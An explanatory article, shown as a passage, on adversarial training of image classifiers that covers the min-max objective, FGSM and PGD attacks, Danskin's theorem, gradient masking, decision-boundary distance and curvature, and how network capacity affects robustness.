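# Why adversarial training gives neural networks robust decision boundaries and standard training does not

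## What are decision boundaries, adversarial examples and adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an attack alters each input to make the model fail, and the model learns from the altered input. Most work on the method concerns neural networks that classify images. After ordinary training, such a network can label photographs almost without error and still mislabel one after a change that no person would notice. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows a picture of a pig that a network labels as an airliner after faint noise is added.

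Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this weakness of deep networks in 2013. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a way to produce such inputs with little computation and trained networks on them. Later researchers treat the version of adversarial training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) as the standard. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still count adversarial training among the most effective methods for making networks robust, although it tends to lower accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs.

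Ordinary and adversarial training can start from the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers and units) but produce networks that divide the space of possible inputs differently. The architecture alone therefore cannot explain why the ordinary network is fragile, and an explanation has to include how training changes the weights. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and much of the theory is about networks with only two layers.

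### Classifiers, boundaries and perturbations

An input x is a list of d numbers. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, d is 784, with one brightness value between 0 and 1 for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image. CIFAR-10, the other usual test, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, with brightness values from 0 to 255. A classifier with weights θ computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score and the output changes from one to the other. If there are only two classes, +1 and −1, the classifier can compute a single score f(x) and output its sign, so the boundary is the set where f(x) = 0.

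Many networks in this literature use the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of its input, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at edges. The network's capacity, the range of functions that an architecture of a given size can represent, limits how intricate this boundary can be.

An attacker adds a perturbation δ, also a list of d numbers, to the input. Without a limit on δ, the attacker could swap the pig for a real airliner, so the definition of an adversarial example needs a set of allowed perturbations. The usual set contains every δ whose norm, a measure of its size, is at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation radius. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry of δ in absolute value, so limiting it to ε lets every pixel change by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of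 the sum of the squared entries. The allowed inputs around x form a box under ℓ∞ and a ball under ℓ2. The two differ greatly in high dimensions. For example, a corner of the ℓ∞ box of radius 0.3 around a 784-pixel MNIST image is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 from the image.

An adversarial example is an input x + δ, with δ in the allowed set, that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers choose ε so that, in their judgement, the change does not alter the correct answer. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an image with 8 bits per pixel carries no information below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. On MNIST, researchers use much larger values of ε, up to 0.3, because the digits are almost pure black and white and stay legible. Mądry and colleagues note an upper limit, since an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5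 can turn any image into uniform grey. Norms also leave out many realistic attacks. The lecture overview by Chan (2020) includes attacks on a single pixel, visible patches and altered stop signs, none of which has to fit inside a small ℓ∞ box.

A boundary is robust, at a given ε and in a given norm, if it lies farther than ε from nearly all correctly classified inputs. A non-robust boundary separates the clean (unaltered) data but passes within ε of many of those inputs. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest attack tried within ε. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so measured robust accuracy may be higher than the true value on those inputs, but never lower.

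### The standard objective and the min-max objective

Training needs a number to reduce. For weights θ and an input x with the right label y, the loss L(θ, x, y) is large when the classifier gives y a low probability. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Standard training looks for weights that minimise the average loss on the n unaltered training examples:

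min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Mądry and colleagues replaced each term by its worst case within the allowed set. They wrote their objective as an expectation over the whole data distribution; on a finite training set it becomes

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that the attacker moves second because the maximum is inside the minimum. The attacker knows the weights and picks a separate δ for each input. If the inner maximum is small enough for some example, no allowed perturbation fools the classifier on that example, including any found by future attacks. This guarantee requires finding the true maximum. For a deep network, the exact search is an integer program with about as many variables as the network has hidden units, and training would have to solve one for every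 example on every pass through the data, so in practice researchers use an approximate search.

### One step of adversarial training

A single training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. For each example, hold the weights fixed and search for a perturbation δ that makes the loss as large as possible.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed inputs x + δ, average it over the batch, and move the weights a small distance against it.

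The next batch meets different weights, so the search in step 2 starts afresh. It relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which backpropagation supplies just as it supplies the gradient for the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used that gradient once, in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Every pixel moves by the full ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss at the starting point. For a linear classifier with two classes this is exactly the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ box. The loss of a deep network bends inside the box, and the direction at the start can mislead. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient again after each:

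xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

Here Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ box this amounts to a clip, pixel by pixel. Suppose a pixel began at 0.50, ε is 0.30, α is 0.01, and the pixel now stands at 0.795. An upward step takes it to 0.805, and the clip puts it back at 0.80. FGSM is the special case of one step with α = ε from the unaltered input. (Despite its name, PGD as an attack climbs the loss.)

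Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01, and on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and 7 steps of size 2, starting each time from a random point in the box. One weight update on MNIST therefore takes about 41 gradient computations instead of one. According to *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, without the random start the network can learn a loss surface that is shallow at the starting points and steep right beside them.

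Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD comes close to the true maximum loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many points far apart in the box, but the losses there were similar, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss.

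The perturbation that raises the loss most may not cause a wrong answer, even when another perturbation would. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, gives the example of a dog picture with four possible labels. One perturbation leads the network to give "dog" a probability of 0.49 and "cat" 0.51, which is a wrong answer with a cross-entropy of about 0.71. Another leads to 0.26 for "dog" and at most 0.25 for each other label, which is still a right answer but has a cross-entropy of about 1.35. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the second perturbation and misses the adversarial example. To avoid this, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, have the attacker maximise the amount by which a wrong class's score exceeds the right one's, while the trainer still minimises cross-entropy.

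### Danskin's theorem and its limits

The weight update in step 3 treats δ as a constant. But the quantity to minimise, for one example, is φ(θ) = max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y), and the worst δ depends on θ. It is not obvious that a gradient which ignores this dependence points the right way. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, supplies conditions under which it does. The set of allowed perturbations must be compact (closed and bounded, for the boxes and balls here), and the loss must have a gradient in θ that is continuous in both θ and δ. If a single δ* then attains the maximum,

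∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

We can compute the gradient of φ at θ by finding the worst perturbation, δ*, and then differentiating the loss as if δ* were fixed. This works because φ and the loss at δ* agree to first order near θ, so they have the same gradient there.

Real networks break these conditions. ReLU units have a kink at zero, and max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, have one wherever two values tie for largest. Mądry and colleagues set this problem aside because the kinks have measure zero, so training should practically never land on one. PGD also finds only an approximate maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a small example in which this can stop training. The example has one ReLU with weight 1, a single data point with input 0 and target 0, squared loss, and an input that may move by up to 1.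 The worst input is 1, where the gradient correctly shrinks the weight. At any negative input, the unit outputs zero, so the gradient is zero and the weight does not change.

A subtler problem arises when several perturbations attain the maximum. Danskin's formula then gives the slope of φ in any direction as the largest of the slopes that they produce. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary that any one of these perturbations is enough to find a direction of descent. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted it with a counterexample, and Cevher, one of the co-authors, has a one-line version. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. If we choose δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so the update moves θ below zero and |θ| grows, however small the step. Mądry and colleagues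 had proved that φ rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction, but at θ = 0 it rises in both directions.

The flaw seems to matter little for image classifiers, though nobody can fully explain why. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training on both datasets, and Cevher remarks that the missing guarantee of descent does not appear to matter in practice. Latorre and colleagues built a method with better descent directions, and it gained robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. But PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of each layer's values), which they say current theory cannot explain. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) guarantees convergence even when the attack only approximately maximises the loss, but requires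 extra assumptions about the smoothness of the loss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) calls adversarial training a heuristic, which is fair because Danskin's theorem motivates the weight update but does not prove that it works on a real network.

### A linear example

Two data points in 101 dimensions are enough to show the difference between a robust and a non-robust boundary. Let z be the point whose first coordinate is 1 and whose other 100 coordinates are each 0.2. The training data are z with label +1 and −z with label −1. A linear classifier with weights w outputs the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the coordinates of x.

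An ℓ∞ attacker lowers the score at z by moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. The score falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The attacker therefore reaches the boundary when ε equals w·z / ‖w‖₁. This ratio is the ℓ∞ distance from z to the boundary, also called the margin of z in that norm. In the ℓ2 norm, the shortest path to the boundary is parallel to w, and the distance is w·z / ‖w‖₂.

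One classifier uses z as its weights. Its score at z is 1 + 100 × 0.04 = 5, and its weights sum to 1 + 100 × 0.2 = 21. Another classifier has the weights (1, 0, …, 0), so it uses only the first coordinate. By symmetry, each classifier's decision boundary is as far from −z as it is from z.

| Weights | Score at z | ℓ∞ distance to boundary | Score after the worst ℓ∞ change of 0.25 | ℓ2 distance to boundary |
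|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 5 | 5/21 ≈ 0.238 | −0.25 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| (1, 0, …, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Both classifiers have a clean accuracy of 100%. At ε = 0.25 in the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can replace z with a point whose first coordinate is 0.75 and whose other coordinates are all −0.05. The weights z give this point a score of 0.75 − 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = −0.25, which has the wrong sign. The weights (1, 0, …, 0) give it a score of 0.75. Robust accuracy is 0% for the first classifier and 100% for the second.

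The first coordinate is a robust feature at this radius because its sign still predicts the label after any allowed change. Each small coordinate is a non-robust feature because it predicts the label on clean data, but a change of 0.25 reverses it. Together, the small coordinates contribute 4 of the 5 units of score under the weights z, so they help on clean data but leave the classifier vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to many tiny changes, all aligned with the weights, adding up to a large change in the score. Random changes mostly cancel out. If each coordinate moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the score under z typically shifts by about 0.56, while an error requires a shift of 5.

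The ranking reverses in the ℓ2 norm, where the boundary of the weights z lies more than twice as far from the data as the other boundary. Any claim that a boundary is robust should therefore specify the norm.

### Representing, reaching and selecting a boundary

Explanations of why the two training methods differ often run together three questions that need separate answers.

Whether an architecture can represent a robust boundary depends on the data, ε and capacity, not on training. In the example, a linear classifier can do so at every ℓ∞ radius below 1. At ε = 1 the boxes around z and −z meet at the origin, so no classifier could be right about both. On other data, linear classifiers can fail before the boxes meet. Mądry and colleagues draw a set of points that a straight line separates, but the line cuts through the boxes around the points, and separating the boxes takes a more complicated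 boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues point to the universal approximation theorem, under which a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any accuracy if the layer is large enough. For networks, the question is therefore how large the layer must be.

The approximation theorem does not establish whether training can reach such a boundary, which depends on optimisation. Optimisation is easy in the linear example because the min-max loss is convex in the weights and so has no poor local minima. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and the perturbations make optimisation harder. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) bounds how abruptly the loss gradient can change between neighbouring weight settings, and the bound contains an extra term that grows with ε. Adversarial training at a large ε may therefore fail because of the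 optimisation, even when the architecture can represent a robust boundary.

An objective selects a robust boundary if it favours that boundary among the solutions that fit the clean data. For a correct label of +1, the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−score)). Multiplying either the weights z or the weights (1, 0, …, 0) by an ever larger constant c sends the clean loss to zero, so the standard objective favours neither boundary in the limit. With perturbations, the loss becomes log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − w·z)), a formula due to Goodfellow and colleagues. At ε = 0.25, this is log(1 + exp(0.25c)) for multiples of z, which never drops below log 2, about 0.69. For multiples of (1, 0, …, 0), it is log(1 + exp(−0.75c)), which goes to zero. The min-max objective therefore rules out the non-robust boundary. Mądry and colleagues make the same point about deep networks in their lecture notes, where they say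 the results of standard training should not surprise anyone because it contains no term for an adversary.

When an objective allows several boundaries, the training algorithm determines which one the network learns. An algorithm's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. In the linear example, gradient descent on the clean data, starting from zero weights, produces only multiples of z, the non-robust choice at ε = 0.25 in the ℓ∞ norm.

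## What changes in a network when it is trained on perturbed data?

The clearest early evidence came from a 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues, which compared the same architecture trained on clean images and on PGD examples. Later methods have reached higher robust accuracies, but the comparison still gives a good idea of what adversarial training improves and what it makes worse.

### Accuracy under attack

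The MNIST experiment used a small convolutional network, a type that applies the same filters at every position in the image. It had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of 1,024 units. After standard training, the network classified 99.2% of the clean test images correctly, but FGSM with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 lowered this to 6.4%, which is worse than guessing among ten digits. After adversarial training at the same radius, accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 95.6% under FGSM. PGD lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy further, to 93.2% with one run of 40 steps per image and to 89.3% with 20 runs of 100 steps.

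CIFAR-10 was harder. The model was a ResNet, a deep network in which blocks of layers add their output to their input, with layers ten times wider than in the original design. Standard training gave a clean accuracy of 95.2%, but 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8 (out of 255) reduced it to 3.5%. Adversarial training gave 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the same attack. It therefore lowered clean accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and the model still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack. Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory".

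A network might resist only the attack used in its training, so the robust networks were also tested against others. One attack replaces cross-entropy with a loss that compares the scores of the right class and the wrong ones. It was no stronger than PGD, leaving accuracy at 94.0% on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the examples on a different network and then uses them on the target. Examples from a separately trained copy of the robust network left accuracy of at least 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, however, accuracy drops sharply soon after the attacker's radius passes the 0.3 used in training.

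In the first layer of the robust MNIST network, only 3 of the 32 filters do anything, and each has a single non-zero weight. Such a filter only rescales the image, and the ReLU after it sets every pixel below some threshold to zero. A pixel more than ε below the threshold stays at zero under any allowed change. This suits MNIST because its digits are nearly black and white. The second layer is sparser than in the standard network, and the output layer has very uneven biases (constants added to each class's score), perhaps because training made the network less likely to predict the classes that are easiest to attack.

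Mądry and colleagues then tried to build these properties into networks by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image. Thresholds and sparse filters may well contribute to robustness, but copying them was not enough to produce it.

### Why random noise does little

Random noise takes much less computation to generate than adversarial perturbations of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues added it to MNIST training images as a control for their own method. With standard training, their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25. Training on FGSM examples lowered the error to 17.9%. Training with a random change of +0.25 or −0.25 to every pixel lowered it only to 86.2%, and training with uniform noise between those values raised it to 90.4%.

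"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that random changes to an input mostly cancel out, and in many cases make the input easier to classify. For a linear score with d weights of the same size, the worst ℓ∞ change of size ε moves the score √d times as far as a typical random change of ±ε to each input value. The ratio is 28 for an MNIST image, which has 784 values, and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072.

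Training with noise can even favour a boundary that is not robust in ℓ∞. In the linear example with data points z and −z, adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate makes the score at z vary around w·z with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. For weights of a given ℓ2 length, the expected loss is therefore lowest when w·z is as high as possible, which happens when w points along z. An ℓ∞ attacker defeats these weights at ε = 0.25. Their boundary is still the farthest from the data in the ℓ2 norm, so noise is not useless in general.

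Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, worked out how rarely noise finds a nearby boundary. Suppose that the boundary is flat and passes at ℓ2 distance r from an image with d numbers. Draw a random point from the ball of radius R around the image, where R is at least r. The probability that the point lies across the boundary is at most

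½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

If a decision boundary is nearly flat, the chance that random noise of a given size pushes an image across it shrinks exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, with noise drawn uniformly from a ball whose radius is ten times the distance to the boundary, the chance is at most about one in ten million. Training on noisy copies would therefore almost never give the network a misclassified input to learn from.

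Their experiments agree with the formula in direction but not in size. They trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes and measured the smallest step along the loss gradient that changed the answer. For the median pair, such a step existed for about 90% of the correctly classified test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. With perturbations up to five times as long as the successful step, at least one of the 2,000 caused an error on 2.6% of the images. At ten times the length, the figure was 40.6%, whereas the formula predicts at most about one image in 5,000. One likely reason for the gap is that the attack searched along only one direction, so the true distance to the boundary was probably shorter than the distance it found. Real boundaries may also be curved. On ImageNet, whose larger photographs had about 150,000 numbers each in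 these tests, perturbations at ten times the length fooled a ResNet on only 2.5% of the images, which fits the predicted effect of dimension.

Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with fresh noise on every image. Even large noise did not make the networks much less vulnerable, and it greatly reduced their accuracy.

This is compatible with a 2019 paper by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues if we take the size of the noise into account. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* argues that errors on noisy images and adversarial examples are two forms of the same phenomenon, so progress on one should bring progress on the other. If a flat boundary lies at ℓ2 distance r from an image, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel moves the image across it with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds r/σ. This is 16% when σ equals r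 and about 0.1% when σ is a third of r. A classifier that makes few errors under strong noise must therefore have a distant boundary. But training on noise pushes the boundary outwards only when σ is comparable to the distance we want. For an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise of that strength hides much of the picture, which would explain the lost accuracy.

*May the Noise be with you* (2023) claims to achieve robustness similar to that of adversarial training by adding Gaussian noise to the first layer. Instead of sampling the noise, the method uses an approximate formula to carry the noise distribution through the network and compute the loss directly. Training adjusts the noise level along with the weights. The claim needs independent tests with strong attacks.

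### One-step examples and gradient masking

FGSM perturbs inputs in a harmful direction and requires only one extra gradient computation. Mądry and colleagues trained the wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at an ℓ∞ radius of 8 and tested all three versions of the network with the same attacks.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
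| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Seven steps of PGD make the second network misclassify every test image, so it is even less robust to this attack than the network with standard training. Testing with FGSM alone would make it seem almost perfectly robust.

The network trained on FGSM examples is more accurate on FGSM-attacked images (95.1%) than on clean ones (90.3%). This is a warning sign, because a true worst-case attack could never raise accuracy when the attacker can leave the image unchanged. Mądry and colleagues attribute the result to label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label in a single step, so it produces a narrow range of patterns that carry information about the label. The network can learn to recognise these patterns instead of moving its boundary away from the images.

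FGSM is a reasonable attack to train on when the radius ε is small, because the loss is often nearly linear close to an image and one step ends near the point that PGD would find. At a large radius, the loss curves too much for a single step to reach that point reliably. Goodfellow and colleagues measured their 17.9% error on MNIST at a large radius and tested with FGSM alone, so the result does not establish robustness to the strongest attack.

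Gradient masking occurs when a network resists gradient-based attacks because its gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples remain close to its inputs. Transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples built on a substitute network, can expose it, because an attacker who knows the target network should do at least as well as one who works from a substitute. Mądry and colleagues found the opposite in an FGSM-trained network. Its accuracy was 95.1% on FGSM examples built on the network itself but only 53.7% on those built on a network with standard training, so its own gradients were less useful for finding its errors. Starting FGSM from a slightly randomised point still left accuracy at 95.0%.

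Weak tests can also produce impossible accuracy figures. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier defence reported to be 70% accurate at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.7, measured with FGSM. At any radius of 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn every image plain grey, so no classifier could do much better than chance.

### How the boundary moves during training

A network's accuracy at one radius does not tell us how far away its boundary is. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated that distance after every epoch, meaning every full pass through the training data. They used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. It works as follows:

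1. Replace each class's score by its linear approximation at the current point.
2. Find the nearest boundary of this linear classifier, for which there is an exact formula, and step to it.
3. Repeat from the new point until the real network changes its answer.

The length of the total perturbation is an upper bound on the true distance to the decision boundary, since a shorter perturbation may exist. Distances were tracked with both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of DeepFool and averaged over 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

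Before training, the decision boundary of the randomly initialised network lay very close to the images, and it moved sharply away during the first epoch. From then on, standard training brought it closer again, quickly at first and then more slowly. The average distance followed the same pattern for training and test images. It is surprising that the boundary moved closer, because one might expect longer training to move it away from the data.

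Overfitting does not explain the shrinking distance well. The distance shrank even in phases when test error was still falling, and it was no smaller for test images than for training images.

Mickisch and colleagues then trained the same architectures with PGD examples replacing half of each batch. The distance from the data to the decision boundary still jumped in the first epoch, but afterwards it stayed fairly high, with only a slight, later decline. On MNIST it rose during training, and the final ℓ2 distance was nearly twice as large as with standard training. They conclude that limited capacity cannot explain why the boundary approaches the data, since the same architecture can keep it farther away. This argument is strongest on MNIST, where both kinds of training brought the error close to zero. On a harder task, a network might have the capacity for a distant boundary or a low error,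 but not both.

Part of the boundary's movement comes from misclassified images, which lay much closer to it than correctly classified ones. Cross-entropy penalises wrong answers heavily, so training pushes the boundary towards these images. Once it passes them, they are classified correctly but still lie close to it. This lowers the average distance of the correctly classified images, though Mickisch and colleagues found that it does not account for the whole decline. Under adversarial training, the boundary also moved towards the misclassified images, but the distance of the correctly classified ones stayed stable or grew.

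A stronger attack might find shorter distances to the boundary than those measured, and gradient masking could make a network's boundary look more distant than it is. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking the distances with other attacks or with formal methods that give lower bounds. They report the same trends for CIFAR-10 but left those results for a later version of the paper.

### The shape of the boundary around an image

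*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) examined the boundary in many directions around the same image, not just at the nearest point. It used standard and adversarially trained versions of two CIFAR-10 architectures, a ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. The adversarial training used an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with brightness between 0 and 1.

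For each image they first searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer. Next they searched for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then for the shortest at right angles to both, and so on. Each search minimises

1 / L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖₂

where L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class and κ sets how heavily length counts. The search must also end in a wrong answer and keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The second condition takes some care. Some earlier work clipped out-of-range pixels afterwards, which changes the direction of a perturbation, so the directions were no longer at right angles.

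The experiment used 100 test images, ten per class, all of which the networks classified correctly. The researchers collected 50 directions for each image. Within the space spanned by these directions, they also drew 100 random directions per image and searched along each for the decision boundary.

An appendix table gives the accuracy of a standard network and an adversarially trained one after perturbations of fixed ℓ2 length. The first perturbation direction is the one in which the decision boundary is nearest.

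| ℓ2 length | Standard, 1st direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% | 83.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% | 10.5% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 65.4% | 0.0% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 0.0% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |

We can read distances from these figures by dividing each one by the clean accuracy at the top of its column. At a length of 0.25 in the first direction, the standard network still classifies 2 of the 100 images correctly, and the adversarially trained network classifies 88 correctly. The median distance to the boundary is between 0.1 and 0.25 after standard training and between 0.5 and 1 after adversarial training. The measurements show that adversarial training increases the distance, although the paper's abstract could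 give the opposite impression. As with DeepFool, these distances are upper bounds.

In both kinds of network, the distance to the decision boundary grows slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and it also tends to change smoothly in between. After standard training, even the 50th perturbation is hard to see, while after adversarial training the perturbations become visible at around the 20th. Paiton and colleagues take these results as evidence against the idea, raised in the first work on adversarial examples, that such examples sit in isolated pockets. They seem instead to fill large connected regions close to the image. Random noise can still miss these regions, because the 50 directions are few among 3,072 and only about 13% of a random perturbation's length lies in the space they span.

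Paiton and colleagues next measured curvature, which is zero for a flat boundary and 1/r for a sphere of radius r. At each point, a boundary in many dimensions has many principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along the surface. A positive value means that the boundary bows towards the image, and a negative value means that it bows away. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so they trained networks with a smooth unit instead, which hardly changed the networks' accuracy. Their formula for curvature was accurate when tested on spheres, where the right answer is known, while two formulas from earlier work were not. They then measured 50 images in ten directions each.

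Adversarial training made the decision boundary flatter than standard training did, both near adversarial examples and at points between two test images. The difference was larger in directions where the boundary is close than in random directions. After standard training, the boundary near an image curved away from it on average, although at every point it curved toward the image in some directions and away in others.

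Robust boundaries can be flatter near each image and still be more complicated overall, as Mądry and colleagues expected. A boundary that curves only gently near each image may still need many turns to pass between all of them. Curvature measurements describe the boundary close to particular images, so they do not settle how complicated the whole boundary is.

Paiton and colleagues also recorded which wrong class lay across the boundary in each of the 50 directions. They summarised the mix by its entropy, which is zero if every direction leads to the same class and grows with the number of classes and how evenly they are spread. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes. It rose from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer but fell from 1.74 to 1.39 for ships. Paiton and colleagues infer that adversarial training makes the classes near an image less informative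 about what the image resembles. The effect is fragile, since in the WideResNet the entropy rose for only six classes, and for cats the change went the other way.

Their results on distance are much more consistent across architectures. With standard training, the ResNet-50 and the WideResNet had boundaries at nearly the same distance from the images. With adversarial training, the WideResNet's boundary was somewhat farther away, in line with its higher robust accuracy. Both differences were much smaller than the difference between standard and adversarial training within one architecture. Curvature followed the same pattern, although they measured it on only ten images for the WideResNet. The comparison is narrow because both architectures are ResNets and each CIFAR-10 result comes from a single trained network. On MNIST, they repeated the training from five random starts and found less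 variation between starts than between images.

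## How large must a network be to represent a robust boundary?

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 architecture with standard and adversarial training, so the two resulting networks differ only in the values of their weights. The robust weights therefore lie in the space that standard training searches, and at this size lack of capacity cannot explain why the standard network is much more fragile.

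The parameter values found by adversarial training also fit the clean training data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a 40-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, once with standard training and once with adversarial training. The standard network classified 100% of the clean training images correctly, and the adversarially trained network classified 99.84% correctly. On test images attacked with ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255), their accuracies were 0.0% and 43.5%, respectively.

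This argument does not show that the architecture can represent a perfectly robust boundary, because the network still misclassifies more than half of the test images under attack. A smaller network might do worse, and the same network might fail at a larger perturbation radius. Limited capacity could also explain some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses.

### What happens as the network grows

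Mądry and colleagues varied the size of their MNIST network while keeping the ℓ∞ radius at 0.3. The smallest version had convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a layer of 64 units. They then repeatedly doubled all the widths, roughly quadrupling the number of weights each time. Four doublings give the network with 32 and 64 filters whose accuracies appear in the previous section.

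The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits with standard training, but with PGD training they predicted one fixed class for every image. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) read the robust accuracies off Mądry and colleagues' graph. Robust accuracy jumps from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters, then climbs to about 95% at 3 million.

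Even without adversarial training, larger networks resisted FGSM slightly better, mainly at small radii. But the largest MNIST network trained on clean images still had an accuracy of only 6.4% under FGSM at a radius of 0.3, so extra capacity cannot replace adversarial training.

The collapse to a fixed class makes sense under the min-max objective. A classifier that gives each of the ten digits the same probability has a cross-entropy of log 10, about 2.30, on every image, and no perturbation can raise it. A network that is right on clean digits but confidently wrong under attack has a higher adversarial loss. If an architecture cannot represent any boundary that is robust to the attack, a constant output may give it the lowest adversarial loss it can reach.

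The linear example with data points z and −z illustrates this. Suppose the architecture allows only weights of the form cz. Any positive c classifies the clean data perfectly, so standard training succeeds. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, the adversarial loss for c ≥ 0 is log(1 + exp(0.25c)), which is smallest at c = 0, where the score is zero everywhere. A negative c misclassifies even the clean data and has a higher loss. Adversarial training fails here only because the network lacks capacity, since the weights (1, 0, …, 0) would solve the problem if the architecture allowed them.

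### Too little capacity or failed optimisation?

Training can also collapse when robust weights exist but gradient descent does not reach them. For example, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) adversarially trained a convolutional network on MNIST from random weights, and training failed to reduce the loss once the ℓ∞ radius exceeded about 0.35. At a radius of 0.4, changing the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, PGD settings or random initialisation did not help, nor did using a ResNet-18.

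The researchers got training to work by first training the network at a radius of 0.3, then using the resulting weights to start five more epochs at 0.4. They also tried raising the radius from zero by 0.01 per epoch.

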